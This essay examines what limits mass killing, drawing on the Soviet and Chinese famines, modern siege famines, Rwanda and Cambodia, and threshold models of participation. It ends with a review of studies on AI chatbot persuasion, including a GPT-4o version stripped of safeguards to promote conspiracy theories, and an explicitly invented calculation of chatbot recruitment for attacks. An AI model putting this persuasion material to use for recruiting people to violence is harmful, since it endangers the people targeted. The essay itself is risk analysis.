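Markevich and colleagues tested whether Ukraine suffered so badly just because it was a farming region with a bad harvest. They compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Nobody had recorded famine deaths by ethnicity, so they checked whether provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths than provinces with similar harvests and urban populations.

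Death rates were much higher in provinces with more Ukrainians. The results imply that a province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. The size of the harvest made no clear difference. The same pattern appeared among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, but not among other minorities, and it had not appeared in the famine of 1892 under the tsars. So it probably didn't come from a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or society.

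The levy seems to have been an important cause. The government took a larger share of the harvest where more Ukrainians lived, and that share would have been 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one without Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues estimate that the higher levy accounts for about half of the additional deaths.

They also calculate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. That figure is less certain than the finding that Ukrainians died at a higher rate. It is a share of the 1.5 million excess deaths that their model predicts for Ukraine, which is well below what demographers have counted. When they measured the famine by missing births instead, bias against Ukrainians explained 54 per cent of the loss in Ukraine. Inferring who died from regional averages is also risky,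 though they found the same pattern when they compared districts within a single province.

A biased levy doesn't prove that Stalin wanted Ukrainians dead, and nobody has found an order from him to create a famine. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the government repressed Ukrainians to get control of agriculture, because they lived on much of the best farmland and had resisted collectivisation especially strongly.

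Davies and Wheatcroft think there was no such plan. In secret letters to Stalin, his closest associates treated the hunger as an evil to be reduced, though they blamed peasants and local officials for it. The secret police criticised local authorities for taking peasants' food stocks. Davies and Wheatcroft ask how anyone could have carried out a starvation policy if neither the party's leaders nor the police knew of it.

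Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, agrees that Stalin did not intend a famine when he began collectivisation, but argues that by 1933 starvation had become a cheap substitute for deporting supposed enemies. Early that year the leadership planned to deport 2 million people, which the secret police estimated would cost 1.4 billion roubles. The leadership then cut the plan to about 550,000 people while deaths from hunger were rising. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't prove that Stalin chose starvation in place of deportation.

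Stalin's public statements are more damaging. In February 1933 he repeated Lenin's saying that whoever does not work shall not eat, and said it applied to idlers as well as the rich. A month later an official report described rural organisations using the slogan as a reason to let people die.

Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who invented the word "genocide", went further than Ellman. De Waal quotes a 1953 lecture in which Lemkin described the starvation of the peasants as part of a plan to destroy the Ukrainian nation, alongside attacks on its intellectuals and clergy. Getty notes in *New Sources and Old Narratives* that many scholars had long rejected the idea of deliberate genocide by starvation. The historian Robert Conquest, once the best-known proponent of the view that Stalin caused the famine on purpose, wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that he did not hold it. He thought Stalin could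 have prevented the famine but put other Soviet interests first.

At a minimum, Stalin knowingly let people starve. His government closed the borders to keep peasants in, which it would have had no reason to do unless it knew they were desperate.

### China from 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China very quickly. By then the government had put nearly all peasants into collectives, where they ate in communal kitchens. They could not store grain privately, trade it or move elsewhere. In 1959 grain production per person fell by about 15 per cent, as in the example above, but the share of the harvest that the government took rose by more than a quarter. When local stores ran out early in 1960, people died in huge numbers.

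Estimates of the death toll run from 16.5 to 45 million. Meng and colleagues found that after the levy of 1959, rural China as a whole still had enough food, with grain worth about 2,300 calories per person a day. They calculate that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,900 for heavy work and healthy child development. These figures rely on official data, though the government corrected the data after Mao's death. Even if the 2,300 figure is somewhat too high, the famine can't have been a simple shortage, and some places must have kept far less grain than others.

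In the famine years, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person. A fixed levy would produce this pattern, whereas one would expect the opposite in a market economy. Officials set quotas at the beginning of the year from harvests that were usually at least two years old, because checking production often took more than twelve months.

To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues estimated what the government would have expected each province to grow and compared it with the actual harvest. Death rates were higher where the gap was larger. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths to the inflexible levy. That leaves more than half for other causes, such as zealous provincial leaders, the priority given to towns and commitments to export grain. The calculation depends on their reconstruction of what planners expected, but the main pattern also appears in data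 from 511 counties, where they measured the famine by how few people born in those years were still alive in 1990.

The government had also damaged its own ability to find out what was happening. In 1957 and 1958 it purged many capable officials, including statisticians. Local leaders could keep more grain by under-reporting the harvest, or might earn promotion by exaggerating it. Mao and his followers distrusted reports of poor harvests. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns in July 1959, before the autumn levy, but the leadership did not reduce the levy.

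Systematic relief began only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported. It could probably have saved many lives by taking these steps a year earlier.

Historians disagree about what Mao intended. Frank Dikötter, who gives the estimate of 45 million, quotes him as telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics such as Anthony Garnaut reply that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. Other evidence counts against a plan to starve the peasants, who were the party's main supporters. In 1957 Mao had warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain.

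The Chinese famine therefore looks more like a disastrous policy than a weapon. But Mao was partly to blame for his own ignorance, because he had made it dangerous to tell him the truth. Marcus's category of recklessness seems to fit the months after Peng's warning better than incompetence does.

### Why famine deaths fell, and why they are rising again

The World Peace Foundation, where de Waal is executive director, keeps a list of famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. In 2017 the list had 61 famines, which together killed just over 100 million people. Almost half of the deaths were in China, so the end of famine there did more than anything else to reduce famine deaths.

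De Waal gives several other reasons. As incomes rose, fewer families spent nearly everything they had on food, and better roads and markets made it easier to move grain to places short of it. Vaccination and clean water mattered even more, because most famine victims, except in China, had died of infections and not of hunger itself. Birth rates fell, which meant fewer small children, who were the most likely to die. Emergency aid also became larger and more professional. De Waal thinks that the deadliness of famines fell more than their frequency after 1945.

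He calls the years from about 1986 to 2010 a generation without a famine that killed a million people. Whether that is right depends on North Korea's famine in the 1990s, which Meng and colleagues say is commonly believed to have killed 2 to 3 million. Even counting that famine, famine deaths have fallen enormously since the middle of the twentieth century.

This trend has since reversed. In The Irish Times' *Deaths from famine are rising from Sudan to Gaza* (2025), de Waal dates the return of famine to about ten years earlier and describes the recent rise in deaths as terrifying. Experts in the same article blame smaller aid budgets, weaker international cooperation and leaders who use food as a weapon. Counting the dead has also become harder. The World Peace Foundation reported that the website of FEWS NET, an American famine warning service, went offline in February 2025.

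Drought alone no longer seems to cause famines on this scale. According to the World Peace Foundation's *War Famines*, all recent famines are associated with war, genocide or both, and about one war in ten leads to a famine that kills at least 100,000 people. Once a country's annual income per person reaches about $1,100, bad weather or an economic shock is no longer enough to cause such a famine, unless war makes the country poor again.

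### Sieges and blocked aid

An army can starve people by surrounding them and keeping food out, without collecting a levy. About a million people died in the German siege of Leningrad during the Second World War. A court later declined to convict the German commander for enforcing the siege, because the laws of war at the time did not forbid it.

The law is now much stricter. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime, and Dannenbaum notes that in 2019 the members of the International Criminal Court approved an amendment extending the court's ban to civil wars.

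Governments and aid agencies now identify famines with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). An area is normally in famine if at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about a third of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day from hunger or its effects. The IPC measures the severity of hunger but doesn't identify who caused it or why.

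War began in **Tigray**, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. In June 2021 an IPC analysis found more than 350,000 people in the most severe category of hunger in Tigray and neighbouring areas. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the analysis. In September 2022 a UN commission found reasonable grounds to believe that the government was using starvation as a method of warfare by denying Tigray food, services and aid. Ethiopia rejected the report. The IPC never formally declared a famine, partly because too little information was coming out of the region.

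**Sudan's** army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The IPC's review committee confirmed famine in the Zamzam displacement camp, near the city of El Fasher, in August 2024. In November 2025 it confirmed famine in the southern town of Kadugli and in El Fasher itself, which the RSF had captured the previous month after besieging it for well over a year. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2025 that the RSF had used starvation as a method of warfare. Both sides have denied obstructing aid. The army-led government also denied that there was a famine, and withdrew from the IPC system in December 2024.

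The IPC confirmed a famine in and around **Gaza City** in August 2025. Israel rejected the finding, denied having a policy of starvation, and blamed Hamas for stealing aid and the UN for failing to distribute it. In December 2025, two months after a ceasefire, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. The International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges that included using starvation as a method of warfare. Both deny the charges, and a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, partly through the living conditions it imposed. Israel called that report distorted and false.

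### Who has to take part

These famines required control of territory, officials to collect or withhold food, and guards to stop people from moving or taking food, but no rare material. Very few of the officials and guards had to be willing to kill. A man who loads a village's last grain onto a cart can tell himself that the village is hiding more, or that the state will send some back. Local leaders in China delivered grain partly because they trusted the government to replace it, and partly because they feared punishment.

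Soviet officials were more reluctant when the killing was direct. Stalin had wanted death to be the usual penalty for people convicted of stealing grain under the decree of August 1932. Courts and police passed more than 200,000 sentences under it by the end of 1933, but only about 11,000 seem to have been death sentences. Ellman sees this as passive resistance by officials who found the decree barbaric and impractical.

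Some officials also objected to the levy. In August 1932 Stalin complained that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against their quotas. He sent two of his closest deputies to enforce collection, and the party later ordered officials to crush any resistance.

A few leaders could decide on such a famine, but they could not carry it out alone. In China about seven men made nearly all the procurement decisions, and they depended on officials in every province, county and collective to obey. A siege needs fewer people because soldiers only have to hold the roads around a town, but it still takes an army that can stay for months.

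## If materials are not the limit on mass killing, what is?

Very few people can raise an army that can keep up a siege for months, or put a grain collector in every county. A defender of the chokepoint argument can reply that the killings in Rwanda and Cambodia, and the great famines, passed through a political and organisational bottleneck. Straus largely agrees. Looking back on his prison interviews in *Studying Perpetrators* (2017), he writes that an effective state, or another institution that can gather people and organise violence, is crucial.

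This reply means giving up the strong version of the argument, but it could still save the small-group version if the killings required some political condition that a small group can't create. The cases suggest five conditions to test.

| Condition | Rwanda, 1994 | Cambodia, 1975–79 | Soviet and Chinese famines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed organisation that holds territory | Army, militias and local officials | An army that had won a civil war | Army, police and party officials |
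| Leaders who choose killing, or keep to a deadly policy | Hard-liners who took over after the president's death | The party's Standing Committee | Stalin and his deputies; Mao and a few colleagues |
| Cooperation down the chain of command | Officials, soldiers and many civilians | Cadres, guards and soldiers | Grain collectors and guards |
| A way to identify victims | Officials knew who was Tutsi | Class, past residence, ethnicity and forced confessions | Largely unnecessary |
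| No outside force able to intervene | Until the RPF won the war | Until Vietnam invaded | Throughout |

### Armies, territory and lists of victims

All these organisers had armed men and ruled the places where their victims lived. Mass killing is possible without that control, but it usually takes more equipment. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, counts the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War as mass killing. The Allies did not control those cities, so they relied on fleets of bombers, enormous quantities of explosives and, eventually, two nuclear weapons. Attackers who can't send men from house to house need weapons that kill at a distance, so materials become a limit again.

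Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a harder case for the defender. In 1996 Rwanda's army, by then under the RPF, invaded to break up refugee camps where soldiers of the old regime were rearming. Many refugees fled west, deeper into Zaire. Straus describes a campaign to hunt them down that probably led to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths. His earlier article cited estimates of 10,000 to 200,000 deaths for the war of 1996–97. Rwanda's government has long rejected such accusations. If Straus is right, the soldiers chased people they did not govern across a foreign country and killed them. The campaign still required an army, and a Congolese rebel movement to act as cover for it.

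Organisers need a way to identify victims only if they are targeting a particular group. Rwanda's killers were, but a grain levy affects whole districts and a siege affects everyone inside the town, so neither requires a list of names. The need to identify victims therefore limits genocide more than it limits mass killing in general.

### How rarely leaders choose it

Nearly every government has an army, a police force and local officials. If these were enough for mass killing, it would be common. According to the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), a new mass killing begins in about 1.4 per cent of countries, or roughly two, in an average year. The project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, counts cases in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group in their own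 country within a year. That threshold is low compared with Leader Maynard's 10,000 deaths a year or the political scientist Benjamin Valentino's 50,000 within five years. Killings as large as Rwanda's, with at least 500 times as many deaths as the project's minimum, are much rarer.

War is far more common than mass killing. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports 65 conflicts involving a state across 35 countries in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 2025 had a record number of conflicts and the Early Warning Project's average leaves out killings that were already under way. States target civilians more often than the low rate of mass killing might suggest. Leader Maynard cites research in which they did so in between a fifth and a third of all wars. Even so, most wars do not involve killing on the scale of the cases in the table.

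This is a problem for explanations that rely only on war, dictatorship or ethnic hostility. In a review of Straus's book *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Paul Staniland notes that many explanations predict far more genocides than occur, and that much of the research doesn't systematically study places where none happened. Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, which had serious conflicts without genocide.

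He summarises three findings in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Killing Campaigns*:

- The more threatened leaders feel in a war, the readier they are to use mass violence, and the readier the public is to accept it.
- Leaders plan their strategy in the light of a "founding narrative", a story about which people the country belongs to. The danger is greatest when that story excludes a group and a crisis makes the group look like an enemy.
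- Some kinds of economy give leaders a reason to moderate violence. A government that lives on exports, for example, may lose its income if the workers flee.

A leader could put a figure on only the third. The other two concern what leaders believe, and scholars disagree about how much beliefs matter. Valentino sees mass killing as a brutal strategy that leaders adopt to counter their most dangerous threats and solve their most difficult problems. Leader Maynard agrees that it is a strategy, but argues that it seems sensible only to people with a certain view of the world. In 1915 Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia. Most Armenians were not siding with Russia, milder precautions were available, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. Mass killing can also defeat its own purpose. When Guatemala's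 army massacred Maya villagers to put down a rebellion, many Maya joined the rebels.

Leader Maynard calls the people who make such choices "security hardliners" and lists six ideas they tend to share. They see the civilians as a threat, as guilty of serious crimes and as outside the political community. They regard killing them as tough and dutiful, expect it to bring great benefits later, and believe they have no alternative. These ideas extend ordinary thinking about war and policing, so a government can adopt them without a plan to remake society.

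One difficulty with this theory is that historians already know which leaders became killers, and can nearly always find hardline remarks once they look. Straus's comparison with countries that avoided genocide is less prone to this mistake, though five countries are a small sample. He also doubts that there is always a single moment of choice. His work in Rwanda led him to think that violence may escalate in ways that even those who started it did not foresee.

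This matters for the chokepoint argument because governments and private groups face different limits. A government already has the organisation needed for mass killing, and usually refrains because its leaders don't want it or see better options. A private group may badly want it but lack the organisation.

### How much of society has to help?

Valentino's *Final solutions* (2001) examined eight cases, including the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia and Rwanda, and concluded that society at large plays a smaller part than people commonly assume. The impetus usually comes from a relatively small group of political or military leaders, who often carry out the killing without active public support. Valentino writes that mass killing is "rarely a popular enterprise in which neighbor turns against neighbor". The 2004 book version concludes that prevention should concentrate on disarming and removing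 from power the leaders and small groups who organise the killing.

Rwanda, the apparent exception, may show only that organisers can draw a large part of the population into mass killing, not that they need to. There were some 200,000 perpetrators, an extraordinary number compared with other genocides, and Straus accepts that mass participation was characteristic of this one. But by his estimates most adult Hutu men did not join an attack, and a small minority probably did most of the killing.

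Valentino denies that mass killing needs the public's active help, while Leader Maynard writes that it generally requires the support or acquiescence of substantial sections of society for months or years. These claims are mostly compatible, because mass killing could require the public not to interfere without requiring its help. Most Cambodians and most Soviet peasants did not want the policies that starved them, but they could not stop them.

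Leader Maynard reports that, in research covering more than a century of mass killings, only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have obeyed reluctantly because refusal meant death. Even the most powerful totalitarian governments relied on a good deal of willing compliance. Threats also can't explain the whole chain of command, since someone at the top has to want the killing and others have to decide to back that person.

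Willing compliance doesn't require strong belief. In Leader Maynard's account, a few perpetrators are devoted to the cause, more half accept the official reasons, and others want promotion or go along with colleagues. An ideology can direct the behaviour of people who don't believe in it once it governs what their superiors reward and what they can safely say. Straus found that the men he met in Rwanda's prisons were ordinary in age, education and family life, though he had expected monsters. They saw themselves as fairly powerless peasants facing a state with exceptional reach.

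If ordinary people will take part in mass killing, willing helpers may not have been the scarcest requirement, at least after a government had committed itself. But the evidence is biased because scholars study killings that happened. A plan that collapsed because too few officers would carry it out may leave hardly any trace, so the history probably understates how often a shortage of helpers has saved people. This bias matters for any claim that machines could replace human helpers.

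"Small" is also relative here, since the core groups in Rwanda and Cambodia probably had tens of thousands of members each. Valentino's view weakens the idea that mass killing needs a mass following, but it gives little support to the idea that a handful of people could do it.

### A hundred people in a square

If the organisers do need others to join in, the number who join may depend less on how many people like the idea than on who is watching whom. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his example.

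Each person in Granovetter's model has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. Rioting is safer in a crowd because the police can't arrest everyone, so a cautious person waits for more company than a reckless one. Imagine 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99:

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window.
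2. One person is now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 1.
3. Two are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

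In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, because everybody whose threshold has been reached is already taking part. According to *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), for everyone to join, more than r people must have thresholds of r or less at every number of rioters r from 0 to 99. In the second square, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails when there is one rioter. It also fails for 100 people who each have a threshold of 1, because none of them will start, even though they are all eager to riot.

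Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If this applies to Rwanda, a village that killed early may not have hated its Tutsi residents any more than one that killed late. Granovetter's threshold model also fits Straus's interviews with prisoners, only one of whom said he had attacked alone.

Granovetter's example is so sensitive to one person's threshold partly because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, drawing the thresholds at random around an average of 25. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. When people occasionally acted against their thresholds, about 3 per cent of the time on average, practically everyone in every crowd joined within 25 rounds, because someone would eventually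 join before their threshold was reached and bring in others. Crowds of 1,000 did so within 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable. In a large population, then, the lack of a second rioter is weak protection against a riot. These results come from simulations, and Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real crowds either.

Granovetter deliberately takes people's preferences as given and asks only how they add up. For mass killing, the model's most serious omission is coercion. The people in his square can stay out of the riot without punishment, but many Rwandans feared what would happen if they refused. The model can include coercion by treating a threat as something that lowers a person's threshold, but then the thresholds are no longer fixed, because an organiser with armed men can change them.

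An organiser can also supply the missing rioter. If a single outsider walks into the second square and starts breaking windows, two people are rioting. That is enough for both people whose threshold is now 2, and soon all 100 have joined. Rogall found that armed outsiders brought in several civilians each. We would expect this if the outsiders often filled such gaps, but threats and orders would produce the same pattern. The model also leaves out rank, and a burgomaster who joins would surely sway more people than a farmer would.

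The same reasoning applies to refusal. Granovetter also gives the example of a strike, where it is dangerous to be among the first few and much safer to be one of many. An official who privately objects to an order is in a similar position. This may be why Stalin reacted so quickly when party committees in some fifty Ukrainian districts spoke out against their grain quotas.

### What groups without a state have done

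In the deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people using knives and the airliners they seized. The attack shows that a small group can kill thousands without a rare material or a mass following. It is a counterexample to the small-group version of the chokepoint argument if the threshold is thousands of deaths, but it falls far short of a threshold of millions. Even the lowest common estimate of deaths in the Rwandan genocide is more than 160 times the attack's toll.

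Larger non-state killings have come from groups that resembled armies or governments. The Early Warning Project counts massacres by rebels and militias as well as states, and at the end of 2024 it listed one by a non-state group in Nigeria as ongoing. The Islamic State ruled cities in Iraq and Syria while killing civilians there. Sudan's RSF, which had been part of the state's own forces, besieged El Fasher before the massacre there. "Non-state" therefore covers both a cell of nineteen and a force that can surround a city, and only the cell is relevant to the small-group version.

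No group without an army or territory has come near the death tolls of Rwanda or Cambodia. That record can't prove that none could, but many violent groups have had the motive, and simple weapons have always been available, so something else has evidently held them back.

### Where the killing failed to start, and where it stopped

Straus counts 12 Rwandan communes without genocide. Eleven were under RPF control or in a demilitarised zone between the two armies. Giti was the only commune under government control to escape genocide.

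Rwanda's government brought genocide to 133 of the 134 communes where it faced no opposing force. The communes differed in wealth, local politics and Tutsi population, and the killing began at different times, but local conditions almost never prevented it altogether. In Maraba, the burgomaster resisted only until his superiors made their position clear. The one exception, Giti, shows that genocide was not inevitable even under that government, but a single commune is too little evidence to tell whether its leaders, its residents or luck made the difference.

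Straus treated 11 communes separately because they had few Tutsi or the rebels arrived quickly. In a government count, each had less than 2 per cent of its prefecture's genocide deaths. This suggests that an early rebel advance saved many Tutsi, though the figures don't separate the communes the rebels reached quickly from those that had few Tutsi. The RPF's victory ended the genocide, but its soldiers also killed Hutu civilians.

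Vietnam's army likewise ended the killing in Cambodia. Neither Vietnam nor the RPF was fighting mainly to rescue the victims. Leader Maynard notes that mass killing sometimes ruins its perpetrators by bringing in outside forces, citing the Khmer Rouge and the Islamic State. No enemy army was close to overthrowing the Soviet or Chinese government during their famine years, and the victims had to wait for those governments to change their policies.

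### Speed and visibility

Killing with simple weapons was fast in Rwanda. Between 500,000 and 660,000 Tutsi died in about a hundred days, or 5,000 to 6,600 a day, which is roughly twice the death toll of the 11 September attacks. The pace was faster at first, since most of the victims had died by the middle of May. In Cambodia, Heuveline's median estimate of violent deaths averages about 800 a day over nearly four years.

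A nuclear bomb can kill tens of thousands of people within hours, and nerve gas in a closed space works in minutes, so almost all the opportunity to save people comes before the attack. A contagious disease allows more time, but it goes on spreading even if the police arrest everyone who released it. Organised killing stops when the organisation stops, so even a late intervention can save people, though it has to come within weeks if the killing is as fast as it was in Rwanda.

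A few people working on a weapon can hide in a rented building, but police who find them can usually stop them. A government preparing to kill is easier to notice, because it has to involve thousands of officials and soldiers, but much harder to stop, because the police work for it. The Early Warning Project's report says that even when warnings were issued in recent cases, they did not prompt enough early action.

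Outsiders do not always notice mass killing, either. Straus was reporting from Zaire in 1996 when he found a mass grave in an abandoned refugee camp, but he could not establish who had killed the people in it. He believes he and his colleagues missed one of the biggest stories of the time, the systematic massacre of the refugees who had fled west. They were focused on the men they took to be the real perpetrators, those who had killed Tutsi in 1994.

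## Can AI persuade people to take part in violence?

Most of the Rwandan perpetrators whom Straus interviewed said recruiters had approached them in person, and the radio station RTLM probably accounted for only about a tenth of participation. Unlike a radio broadcast, recruiters could answer people's doubts, but they had to go from door to door and so reached fewer people at once. An AI chatbot can hold separate conversations with a million people, so it might do the work of many recruiters.

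In experiments, chatbots have changed people's political opinions and got them to sign petitions and give money. Researchers could not ethically test whether a chatbot can get someone to attack another person. Conclusions about violence therefore have to draw on evidence of these milder effects, tests of what AI models will write, and a few real cases.

### Changing opinions

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained among the GPT-4o participants whom the researchers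 surveyed again.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point. Filling the conversation with facts, or with statements that sounded like facts, helped much more. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small, freely available model to be persuasive, and its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so restricting access to the largest models would not keep persuasive AI away from an organiser.

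Elections are a harder test because many voters have already made up their minds. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The pro-Harris chatbot still moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and similar chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

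Some studies find smaller effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured effects of 2.5 to 4 points and found no clear evidence that a conversation worked better than a single generic message. In the larger British study, by contrast, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

These results don't show whether AI is better at persuasion than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing several models with human persuaders. The humans included professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best of them could win £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

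| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (percentage points) | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it was no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

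All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers typing messages. In Rwanda, recruiters were often officials or neighbours standing at the door, sometimes with armed men nearby, so an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater would not necessarily be more persuasive than they were.

The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is a serious weakness for a long political campaign, but it would matter less in a mass killing as fast as Rwanda's.

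### Signing, giving and clicking

An organiser needs people to act, and changing what they think may not be the way to achieve that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition with their own name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher with the persuasive chatbot in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

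The chatbot was less successful at persuading people to do a more tedious task. Participants could raise money for the cause by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks on average. That difference was no longer statistically significant when one of the petitions was excluded.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much the chatbot changed opinions was practically unrelated to how many additional signatures it got (a correlation of 0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who did. The chatbot therefore seems to have worked more by getting sympathisers to act than by turning opponents into activists. RTLM may likewise have worked mainly through people already close to the violence.

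Donating money is a slightly more demanding test than giving a signature. In their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

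### Beliefs that people keep to themselves

Rumours of a conspiracy have often helped to justify killing, as when RTLM accused Tutsi civilians of plotting with the rebels. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it.

Researchers removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it still reduced belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory,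 it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that gave a false impression.

After talking with a second chatbot that corrected the false claims, people were less convinced than they had been at the start. But those corrections came immediately, whereas people who hear a rumour during a war may wait weeks for a correction or live under a government that blocks it.

In the last of their four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. When models argued against a theory, people became less likely to share posts supporting it, by 24 percentage points. When models argued for it, sharing changed little, even if the models raised belief by around 20 points. This may be because people worry about their reputation when others can see what they say. That worry is some protection against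 mass violence, which people usually commit in front of others, but it could fail once they think everyone around them agrees.

### Why no experiment can settle it

Even a successful experiment on petitions is weak evidence that AI can persuade people to take part in violence. Signing a petition takes a minute, is legal, and harms nobody. Someone who joins an attack risks injury, prison and revenge, and has to overcome any reluctance to hurt another person. Most participants in these experiments also lived in stable countries, and researchers paid them for their attention.

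To measure the effect on violence directly, researchers would have to try to make people violent and see whether anyone got hurt. No ethics committee could approve that, and telling participants the truth afterwards would not help a victim. Costello and colleagues would not even let participants publish posts in favour of a conspiracy theory, so they measured what people said they would share. A safer experiment could ask participants whether they approve of violence, or test whether they would press a button that seemed to hurt someone. But approval is an opinion rather than an action, and participants who suspect that the button hurts nobody may press it more readily than they would if they knew the victim was real.

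Better evidence might eventually come from natural experiments, as it did for radio and Facebook. For example, if a chatbot that encouraged violence went offline in some towns but not others, researchers could compare the towns, though only after violence had occurred.

### A chain with invented numbers

A rough calculation can show which gaps in the evidence matter most. Imagine a country with 10 million adults, where an organiser uses a chatbot to recruit people for attacks while the police are still trying to prevent them. **Every number in the table is invented.**

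| Factor | Invented share | People left | Is there evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: the chatbot can contact them | 50% | 5,000,000 | Some. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but not ones run by an organiser |
| Attention: they talk to it for ten minutes | 2% | 100,000 | Very little, because researchers usually pay people to take part |
| Change of belief: it convinces them that violence is right | 10% | 10,000 | Good for ordinary politics, none for violence |
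| Action given belief: they decide to take part | 0.1% | 10 | Only for petitions, small donations and similar acts |
| Opportunity and impunity: they can do it, and nobody stops them | 50% | 5 | Historical cases, but no experiments |

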